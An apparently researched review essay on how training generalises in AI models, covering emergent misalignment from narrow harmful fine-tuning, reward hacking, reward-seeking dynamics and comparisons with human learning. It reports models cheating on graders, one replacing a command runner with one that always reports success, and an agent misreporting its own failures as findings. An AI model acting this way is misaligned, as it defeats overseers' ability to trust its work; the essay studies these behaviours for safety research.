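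There is stronger evidence that models learn something new when they train on subjects that are rare in pretraining. Cheng, Hao and colleagues tested four models trained from the same 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Three had trained mainly on mathematics or science, and scored between 0.1 and 1 per cent on new zebra puzzles. The fourth had trained on all six subjects, including zebra puzzles, and scored 39 per cent. It also solved puzzles that the untrained model failed to solve in many attempts. Part of this gain may have come from learning to write answers in the required table format. Researchers could measure how much by teaching the untrained model the format on puzzles with only one or two clues, then comparing the models again.

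## Narrow training that changes an AI system's conduct widely

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, write that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated the eradication of humanity. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for harmful conduct across many subjects that appears after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example. It looks like the opposite of the human pattern, in which weeks of practice at one task leave nearly everything else unchanged.

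### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each followed by code with a security flaw that the reply did not mention. They then asked the model eight open questions on topics such as boredom and making money quickly. Another AI model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, how safe and well-meaning it was) and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. About 20 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. The researchers had selected those eight questions, and on a larger set that they registered in advance the rate was about 6 per cent.

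Copies of the model trained on secure code gave no misaligned answers. As another control, other copies were trained on the same insecure code, but with requests in which the user wanted insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a computer security class. These copies gave almost no misaligned answers either, so the flawed code alone does not cause the change. It seems to matter that the replies harm someone who wanted ordinary help.

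*Nature* published the study in January 2026, and by then other researchers had produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and much else. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on people's replies to chemistry questions on an online forum. The most downvoted replies caused more misalignment than the most upvoted replies to the same questions, but the upvoted replies also caused some. Good chemistry answers are unlikely to teach a model malice, so part of the effect may occur because fine-tuning weakens earlier safety training.

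### Spread across subjects and across tasks

Most early tests varied only the subject of the questions and used one kind of request, such as advice. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advising, tutoring, criticising and summarising). They fine-tuned a separate copy of a model on bad answers for each of the 12 combinations, then tested every copy on all 12. The result is a transfer matrix, which shows how much misconduct learned in one combination appears in each of the others.

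Misconduct spread strongly from one subject to another when the task stayed the same, and less strongly from one task to another. Advising and tutoring were an exception, since training on either strongly affected the other. Askin and colleagues suggest this is because both tasks let the model tell the user directly what to do.

The choice of questions may explain part of this pattern. A question about a risky investment has many plausible but harmful answers, while a request to summarise a passage of mathematics has very few. A model could therefore have acquired a general tendency to cause harm and still have few chances to show it in summaries. Askin and colleagues avoided this problem by repeating the experiment in an artificial language, where every task had two coherent answers and the researchers labelled one of them misaligned. Similarity between tasks still mattered more than similarity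 between subjects.

Misconduct can also pass from one model to another through harmless text. In one method, a well-behaved student model writes its own answers, and a misaligned teacher model only scores how likely it would have been to write each word. Training then pushes the student towards the teacher's preferences. Training on varied everyday prompts raised the share of one student's answers that were misaligned from 6.7 to 67 per cent. Training on about six times as many mathematics problems raised it to 25 per cent. In a similar experiment with another model, removing every misaligned answer before training did not reduce the effect.

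### Similarity inside the base model

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread is predictable from the model as it was before the harmful fine-tuning. They ran the training prompts through this base model, recorded the activity in one of its layers as a list of numbers, and averaged the lists to find the centre $c$ of the training data. For a test prompt with activity $a$, the distance from the training data is

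$$d = 1 - \frac{a \cdot c}{|a|\,|c|}$$

This distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they have nothing in common. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the models and scored their answers to 822 prompts from real chatbot users. Prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. We would expect something like this from gradient similarity, because examples that produce similar activity tend to depend on the same weights.

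The correlation is probably weaker for individual prompts, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at similar distances and reported whichever layer gave the best result. In three of the four datasets, prompts near the training data were also more open-ended, which left more room for harm. The correlation also held in the fourth, the insecure-code data, which did not have this problem.

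Li and colleagues also changed the format of the training data without changing its content. In one dataset, a user asks whether a new exercise routine affects eligibility to donate blood and gets false advice. In the altered version, the user asks for a short program that decides who is eligible, and the program contains the same false rule. Format changes like this, including changes from code to advice, cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5 per cent.

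A rival explanation is that pretraining text contains many villains, and fine-tuning strengthens a malicious persona the model already has. Researchers had found a direction in models' internal activity that seemed to represent this persona whatever the training data. Li and colleagues found that the directions from training on medical and on financial advice were similar (a cosine similarity of 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model worse. These results are strong evidence against a single mechanism for bad behaviour, but a model may still have several malicious personas that different training data strengthen.

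### Different kinds of misconduct

Two models can give the same number of misaligned answers and still misbehave in different ways. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark, EMERGE, that separates eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 harmful datasets each, and excluded test questions from the same subject as the training data. Each score is the increase in the rate of misconduct divided by the largest increase possible. If a model deceived in 60 per cent of tests before fine-tuning and 80 per cent afterwards, its score is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. The last column of the table gives the average change on three tests of ability, in percentage points.

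| Model | All eight kinds | Deception | Dangerous content | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.172 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.083 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.105 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.088 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 | +0.3 |
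| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | +0.2 |

For 12 of the datasets, the researchers also trained a control copy on harmless answers to the same prompts. These copies hardly changed, so the results cannot be due to the fine-tuning procedure or leading test questions. The original insecure-code data had a surprisingly weak effect. Averaged over the eight models, it produced no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions, although discrimination rose by 0.18.

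The two newest models changed least, but this may not mean that newer models are safer. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method adjusted only part of it, which Domingues and colleagues think could explain why it barely changed. Gemma-4-31B changed little overall, but its deception score was close to Llama's. The benchmark also uses AI judges and one training run per combination, and it excludes incoherent answers, which became more common in every model. Ministral's high score may be partly due to lost ability.

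### Reward hacking that stayed narrow

Reinforcement learning can teach a model misconduct without any examples of it if the scoring has a flaw. The model can learn to exploit the flaw to get a high score without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that a model that learned to reward hack on programming tasks later sabotaged work and cooperated with malicious users.

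Researchers later tried this with other models, training OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on programming tasks with many different loopholes. Both learned to cheat, and they also cheated more on new tasks, particularly programming ones. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and once replaced the program that runs commands with one that always reported success. But unlike the earlier models, both scored close to zero on tests of sabotage, cooperation with malicious users and other severe misconduct. It made no difference when the researchers told the models during training that cheating was evil, hoping that disobedience would spread.

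Both models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad examples. They may have learned only a set of tricks from reward hacking, instead of a general disposition. Anthropic's models had also read documents describing the hacks, or prompts about them, before reinforcement learning, which may have linked cheating to other bad behaviour. However, nearly all the two models' tasks involved programming, and their training may have been too weak to change their wider conduct. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that even the tendency to cheat on new programming problems depends on the model, since it spread much more readily in the GPT-OSS family than in Qwen 3. Publication bias probably also makes broad misalignment from reward hacking look more common than it is.

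### Training on beneficial traits

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good conduct spreads in the same way. They wrote realistic conversations that each called for one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness or openness to correction. They replaced 5 per cent of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared that model with one that had the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

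The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 other tests of safety and good conduct, with an average improvement of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three. A further model trained on the same conversations, but rewarded for general helpfulness, did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, so the rewards mattered more than the conversations.

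In the strictest version, the 5 per cent consisted only of conversations about health. This model did better on 17 of 19 tests in other subjects, by an average of 11.3 points. On programming problems that could be passed only by cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 14 to 40 per cent. But on the test closest to Betley and colleagues' questions, it scored 0.877 compared with 0.840, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

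These improvements spread more widely than those from most training on skills, though the tests differed from the training mainly in subject. Admitting doubt about a diagnosis, which the model was rewarded for, is very similar to admitting doubt about an engineering plan. The result for cheating is harder to explain this way. The tests also overlap, so the 44 improvements are not all independent evidence, and many of the tests are OpenAI's own.

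The training also seemed to protect against later harm. When the researchers fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, the score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.36 in the comparison model and by 0.08 in the model trained on the traits. But the comparison model had not been through reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that any kind of reinforcement learning might have had this effect. The test of harmful instructions allows a fairer comparison, with a model that had the usual training. When the researchers told the models to act as a bad medical adviser, scores on health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144 in the model with the usual training and from 0.455 to 0.336 in the model trained on the traits.

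OpenAI has not published the training data. For *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) wrote their own data and reproduced the main results with GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model. The effect was much weaker in the other models they tried. They suspect that their data were not good enough for those models, or that newer models have less room to improve.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

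Reinforcement learning can also make a trait more common when nobody intends to reward it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average level $z$ is

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

where $w$ is how strongly training favours each answer. Suppose 20 per cent of a model's answers flatter the user, and flattering answers earn a reward 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the rest. If training makes each kind of answer more or less common in proportion to its rewards, flattery rises to 12 / 52, or 23 per cent, after one round. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates of this kind closely tracked how traits changed in language models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a related equation to predict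 how much each part of a model's reward will rise. After the researchers fitted one constant to a single training run, the predictions correlated at 0.79 with the results of 318 runs.

Reward-seeking is a trait that could benefit from this in almost any training. A reward-seeking model works out what the scoring system will reward and does that, whether or not it is what the developers wanted. *Physics of RL* offers a toy model of when this wins out over ordinary skill. If a model seeks reward on a share $p$ of its attempts, its expected reward on a task is

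$$R = p\,r + (1 - p)\,s$$

where $r$ is the average reward for reward-seeking attempts and $s$ the average for the others. Training increases $p$ as long as $r$ is larger than $s$, but it also improves ordinary skill, which raises $s$. Once $s$ catches up, reward-seeking has no further advantage. Variety matters because the model has to learn ordinary skills separately for each kind of task, while a habit of seeking reward might work for all of them.

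In a simplified example, a model starts by seeking reward on 1 per cent of attempts and trains for 1,000 rounds, divided equally among several kinds of task. Reward-seeking has an advantage for the first 100 rounds on each kind of task. Each of those rounds adds 0.02 to the log-odds of reward-seeking, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which start at −4.6. The table shows how often the model seeks reward after training, depending on how much of the change carries over to other kinds of task.

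| Kinds of task | Everything carries over | A tenth carries over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7% |
| 3 | 80% | 10% |
| 10 | Over 99% | 31% |

The total amount of training is the same in every row. The result depends heavily on how well reward-seeking transfers, which the toy model assumes but does not explain. In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a more general framework in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It also predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings.

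Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) taught models that their grader's preference differed from that of their users or developers, then observed which preference the models followed. Versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in a training run sided more with the grader. Apollo Research reports that a copy of GPT-OSS-120B that had learned to cheat shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 per cent on average, compared with 33 per cent for the original. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, did not find the effect in a similar experiment with Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

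These experiments compare more reinforcement learning with less, so they do not test the prediction about variety. Results from the models that learned to exploit many loopholes come closer to testing it. Those models sought reward more often, but mostly on tasks like those they had practised, and they often missed easy opportunities on other tasks. Either their training was not varied enough or reward-seeking transfers less well than the theory requires.

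### Do dispositions spread further than skills?

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as lying or admitting doubt. One proposal is that dispositions spread further than skills because models already have them from pretraining. A model pretrained on text with many lies and honest corrections can write both, so fine-tuning only has to change how often it does each. But if a model can't solve a kind of logic puzzle, fine-tuning has to teach it how.

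EMERGE is consistent with this. In four of the eight models, misconduct rose by about a fifth or more of the maximum possible increase, while ability changed by less than two points. But the training data taught those models no new skill, so the comparison is unfair. If the proposal is right, training on other subjects should also affect skills learned in pretraining, as it did with mathematics and programming in Cheng, Hao and colleagues' experiments. The important difference would then be between what a model can already do and what it still has to learn, with dispositions usually in the first group.

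Zhang and colleagues' results give the proposal modest support. If harmful fine-tuning only released behaviour learned in pretraining, the fine-tuned model should give harmful answers to the same questions as the pretrained model. The average correlation between the two models' scores was about 0.30, which accounts for 9 per cent of the variation. A model's internal activity when it read a question, measured before harmful fine-tuning, predicted 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in later scores. Earlier training therefore has some influence on where misconduct appears, but the fine-tuning data also matter.

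Askin and colleagues tested this more directly by varying the share of misaligned answers in their artificial language's pretraining data from 32.5 to 100 per cent. As the share increased, the rate at which misconduct spread to other subjects rose from about 7 to 15 per cent for the hardest task but stayed between 15 and 18 per cent for the easiest. Even the lowest share included many misaligned answers, so this comparison can't show what happens when pretraining contains none. In a related experiment, misconduct spread more widely from tasks that the model had learned well.

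Dispositions can also spread without any pretraining on text. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small networks to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, then had them choose between pairs of objects they had not trained on. The networks chose consistently enough that a single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in 90 per cent of new pairs. Networks trained on one goal and then another kept some preference for features of the first. The first stage of training here played the role that pretraining plays in a language model under the proposal.

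Safety training can have a similar influence. Askin and colleagues found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on good answers from almost any one subject and task restored good conduct nearly everywhere, whereas bad conduct had spread unevenly. They suggest that the models' extensive safety training may explain a similar difference in their teacher-and-student experiments. If so, dispositions spread most easily when any earlier stage of training, not only pretraining, has established them.

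To separate the explanations, researchers could pretrain four small models on text that includes both a particular disposition and a particular skill, only the disposition, only the skill, or neither. They would then train one copy of each model on narrow examples of the disposition and another on narrow examples of the skill, stopping when each copy had improved equally on its own examples. If pretraining explains the difference, the disposition and the skill should spread about equally far when the text included both, and neither should spread far when the text included neither. If dispositions still spread further in both cases, something else must be the cause, perhaps that almost any question gives a model a chance to be honest or dishonest, while few call for a particular skill.

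## Observations of released AI models and the comparison with human specialists

Outside researchers can retrain small models and measure what changes, but they can usually only observe the largest companies' models as finished products. In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, argued from such observations that AI models resemble a person who has practised one thing too much.

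### Two arguments from 2025

In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever was puzzled that models did so well on hard tests while their effect on the economy lagged far behind. He described a user who asks a model to fix a bug in a program. The model introduces a second bug, and when the user points this out, it brings back the first. He suggested that reinforcement learning may make models too single-minded, and that when developers choose which training tasks to build, they may take ideas from the tests on which they hope to publish good scores. If they do, and skills transfer poorly, a model's scores will rise faster than its usefulness.

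Sutskever compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever thought models were a more extreme version of the first student, because developers train them on every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

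The example of the two students doesn't show that long practice makes people narrow. Anyone who does very well after 100 hours is an exceptionally fast learner, and would probably have the better career whatever the other student had practised. The same selection effect can make athletes who practised several sports look better prepared. Patel asked what the student with 100 hours had been doing beforehand, and Sutskever answered that such people have the "it" factor. To learn anything about the effect of practice, we would have to compare two students who learn equally fast but had spent their time differently.

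Sutskever claimed more broadly that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He pointed out that teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours. Evolution may have prepared people for seeing and moving, but it can't have prepared them for mathematics or programming, which are too recent. Since people learn those quickly and reliably too, he concluded that they must have a better general method of learning.

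Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, takes a similar view in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, an undated letter illustrated with a chart of progress up to 2025. According to Ng, models became general by training on the public web, and progress got harder once developers had used nearly all of it. To improve a model in one programming language or one area of medicine, developers now have to find or generate relevant data, then clean and rephrase it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they build many simulated environments for it to practise in. People see far less text and do far less of this practice, but can handle a wider range of tasks. Ng still expected rapid progress, both from such piecemeal additions and from the limited transfer that models do show.

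### What released models could do by late 2026

Some of the examples in these arguments are now out of date. Ng wrote that models struggled to use simple websites reliably. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations. Those tasks are much longer than filling in a form, but the model still fails more than a quarter of them, so it is not yet reliable.

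The behavior Sutskever described, in which a model swaps one bug for another, is also less typical than it was. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on work in several fields and found that its weaknesses are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". Mollick asked it to turn a small keyboard with light-up keys into a game console, a task for which there seemed to be no public instructions. The model learned to operate the lights and the knob by studying the keyboard's own software, and it wrote six playable games on its first attempt. Reading code and writing simple games were already familiar tasks, so this is transfer to a new object more than to a new skill.

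The same model rebuilt a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate and dull, and the second was a children's game that involved ringing bells. The model fixed each problem in minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 challenges Sutskever's broader claim more directly. This test measures how efficiently a system learns to solve unfamiliar game-like environments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9 per cent, and quotes the test's makers as finding that the model used actions more efficiently than their human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. MindStudio, an AI company, notes that earlier models took the test under less favourable conditions, so Astra's improvement over them may look larger than it was. It also reports that the test's makers don't regard a near-perfect score as proof of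 general intelligence. A developer can train a model on many similar games beforehand, and nobody can tell from the score alone how much of this OpenAI did.

We can therefore no longer assume that the best models learn unfamiliar tasks much less efficiently than people do. Sutskever's point about the total amount of data still holds, because Astra was pretrained on far more text than anyone could read before it played these games.

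The gap between test scores and useful work has also persisted. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models work that staff at the research organisation Epoch AI do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and judged the results by the standards they apply to employees. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Models did better at clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than at work that called for judgment. In a pilot experiment, Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22 per cent of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

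The overall verdict was the same for newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, and none met the standard for an employee. The six included the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale.

Poor transfer is only one possible reason for the gap. Hong and colleagues mention that developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks, as Sutskever suspected, and that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade. Another reason is that work often has to meet every requirement before anyone can use it. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 65 per cent of the time, independently of the rest. It will complete the whole task about 1 per cent of the time (0.65¹⁰). At 95 per cent per requirement, it will succeed about 60 per cent of the time.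 A model could therefore improve steadily at everything and still have little economic effect until late in that improvement. The economic effect may already have begun, since Epoch partly automated one charting task after Fable 5.1 became good enough at it. Hong and colleagues then removed that task from the evaluation, so the remaining scores slightly understate how well models can do the job as a whole.

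Models are also uneven across fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 170 on Epoch's mathematics scale, a record at the time, but 164 on its software scale, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. According to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the top score on the main index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. If the software scale moves at about the same rate, Astra's 3-point deficit equals about eleven weeks of progress.

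Other comparisons of programming ability give conflicting results. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, tried Astra before its release and counted it among the first "fully capable AI Engineers". *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first on 206 tasks across 11 fields but calls it bad at software engineering. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) uses private company code unavailable on the internet, and the best performer, Fable 5.1, solved 38.8 per cent of its problems. The low score may mean that skills learned on public code transfer poorly to private code, or just that the problems are hard. Separating these explanations would require public problems of equal difficulty. The benchmark also has only ten tasks, so a different ten could give a very different score.

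### Why scores on different tests rise together

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compared scores on eight benchmarks, including school mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and found that all 28 pairs were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82. For the 19 models with complete results on five core benchmarks, a single weighted combination of scores, chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible, accounted for 90 per cent of it. The equivalent figure for people's scores on mental tests is usually 40 to 60 per cent.

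It would be easy to conclude that training in one subject helps with all the others. But developers add training data in many subjects at once, which would produce the same correlations without any transfer. Suppose model $i$'s score on test $j$ is

$$X_{ij} = a_j + t_i + e_{ij}$$

where $a_j$ depends on how easy the test is and $t_i$ is how much training in every subject had improved by the time the model came out. The last term, $e_{ij}$, is particular to one model on one test. If the $e$ terms are unrelated, any two tests correlate at

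$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(t)}{\mathrm{Var}(t) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

If $t$ has a standard deviation of 15 points because the models span several years, and $e$ has a standard deviation of 5, the correlation is 225/250 = 0.9. With five tests, a single component then accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.9)/5, or 92 per cent of the variation, which is close to Krakauer's figure. In this example, mathematics training has no effect on programming, and the scores rise together because developers got better data for both.

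If we compare only models released at about the same time, so that $t$ has a standard deviation of only 5, the correlation falls to 0.5 and the component's share to 60 per cent, even though the models learn in the same way as before.

Krakauer found that the component's share on four benchmarks fell from 92 per cent for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 per cent for those released after September 2024, when developers began to train models specifically to reason. Krakauer suggests that models were becoming more specialised. However, the later group contains only four models, and with so few, even completely unrelated scores on four tests would give a component with a share of about 60 per cent on average. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm the change.

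Larger samples still show a strong common component. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found one in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer cites an analysis by Ilić and Gignac in which the common component accounted for 66 per cent of the variation among 591 models. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports 81.5 per cent for 83 models across six kinds of creative work. But researchers who use more tests can find more separate abilities. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) analysed 60 models on 44 tasks and identified several distinct skills, including understanding long documents.

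Model size is another common cause. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that, across 29 models, the most important factor, comprehension, correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. A larger model may learn law better from legal text and mathematics better from mathematical text, without either subject helping the other.

The same caution applies to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that this was above the trend from before GPT-6 Astra. That is good evidence of faster progress on the tests in the index. Researchers can't tell how much of that progress was transfer without knowing what each developer added to the training, and developers don't publish the full mixture. As with correlated abilities in people, measuring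 transfer requires an experiment that trains one ability and tests another. Such experiments on smaller models have found effects ranging from large gains to large losses.

### Tests given to both people and models

Giving people and models the same unfamiliar problems allows a direct comparison. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2024) compares them on letter puzzles such as "if a b changes to a c, what does g h change to?" (The expected answer is g i.) The researchers also used the same kinds of puzzle in the Greek alphabet and in an invented alphabet of keyboard symbols, and they always provided the order of the characters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine, and about 54 runs of each model.

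| Group | Latin letters | Greek letters | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

People did equally well with all three alphabets, while every model got worse as the alphabet became less familiar. Claude 3.5 could usually identify which symbol came before or after another, so not knowing the order doesn't explain its drop in performance. Llama had trouble with the order.

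These results come from 2024 models that had no room to work through a problem in writing, because Stevenson and colleagues limited each answer to ten tokens, or word fragments. Current models can write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so the scores are weak evidence of how well they could do on the same puzzles.

Haznitrama and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on versions of three psychological tests. The first was a matrix reasoning test like those in the working memory trials. The second involved searching boxes for hidden tokens without reopening empty ones. The third involved working out an unstated rule for sorting cards, then noticing when it changed. The best models matched or exceeded people on the text versions of all three. On the text matrices, for example, GPT-5 got 54 per cent right when choosing from eight options and 60.5 per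 cent when writing its own answer, compared with 43 and 44 per cent for people.

The models did worse with pictures. In the box search, adding a text description to the picture raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99, although the text contained no new information. People, by contrast, found matrices harder as text than as pictures. In an earlier study, people had averaged 81 per cent on the picture versions. The format of a test can therefore affect whether models seem better or worse than people at reasoning.

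Only 9 to 11 people took each test, and the models didn't have to remember their earlier moves because they could reread a full record of them. When people had the same record, their average score on the box search rose from 0.90 to 0.98. The comparison is therefore a poor measure of memory, but it does show that by early 2026 unfamiliar rules alone no longer made the best models fail when the problem was given as text.

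### How far the comparison with people holds

Human specialists and specialised models differ greatly in what they know and how much data they have learned from before they specialise. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, a speculative essay, observes that even a weak language model of 2024 knew about far more subjects than any individual person, while people learn from far less data. Sutskever thinks pretraining has no human equivalent. In his view, a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data a model has and knows much less, but knows it more deeply.

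Because pretraining is broad, a little further training can bring out abilities that a model already has. Training with random rewards improved some models at mathematics, but nobody would expect random marks to do the same for a pupil. The small far-transfer effects in human trials therefore poorly predict how much a model's scores will change on subjects that the further training did not cover.

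The amount of practice is easier to compare. In one experiment described earlier, models trained on 48,000 mathematics problems. A person who spent ten minutes on each would need 8,000 hours, not far short of Sutskever's 10,000. That person couldn't spend those hours practicing other things, which is one reason human specialists are often ordinary outside their field. Developers can train the same model on other subjects as well, and the earlier experiment that combined six subjects suggests that this causes little loss of skill. Extreme skill at programming contests is therefore weak evidence that a released model will be poor at law or medicine. The evidence would be stronger if the model had trained only on contest problems after pretraining.

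Models and people may also differ in how much of the system training can change. Gradient descent can in principle change every weight in a network, though researchers often hold most of them fixed. Nobody knows what share of the brain's connections a few weeks of memory practice can change. The essay on human-like networks gives a very loose estimate of 100 trillion connections in the brain, about a thousand times the number of parameters in GPT-3, a language model from 2020. These counts don't show how widely the effects of training will spread, because a small change to weights that many tasks share can affect all of those tasks. But narrow training does seem more likely to harm other abilities in models than in people. Few people would worry that learning the n-back might impair their ability to follow instructions, whereas models fine-tuned on mathematics scored far lower on following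 instructions, even if part of the loss came from the format of their answers. We therefore can't assume that narrow training is at worst a waste of time for models.

Untrained tasks are also much harder to identify for a model than for a person. Psychologists can be fairly sure that their participants have never done the n-back. But a supposedly new task may have appeared in a model's pretraining data, or a developer who wanted a good score may have trained the model on a close copy. In the second case, the test measures near transfer, even if it is named after a broad ability. Sutskever's point that a higher score on a practised kind of test is weak evidence of wider ability still holds for both people and models, because it doesn't depend on models learning as people do.

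Transfer depends on similarity in AI models, as it does in people, but people can't judge that similarity just by looking at the tasks. To a person, a problem about boxes seems like the same task whether the boxes are shown in a picture or described in text, but GPT-5 did far better with the text. Measuring a model's internal activity is a more promising way to judge similarity. In Li and colleagues' experiments on harmful fine-tuning, the distance between a new prompt and the training data, measured this way, predicted much of how far bad conduct spread.

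The analogy between human specialists and AI models is weakest for conduct. Sutskever's example compares students' skill, Ng writes about knowledge and tasks, and the human trials mostly measured memory, reasoning and school results. Hardly any tested whether practice at one task made people more honest or more willing to cause harm. Training a model on insecure code can cause harmful behavior on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. Evidence that brain training leaves people's reasoning unchanged is therefore no reason to expect a model's bad habits to stay within the kind of work where it learned them.
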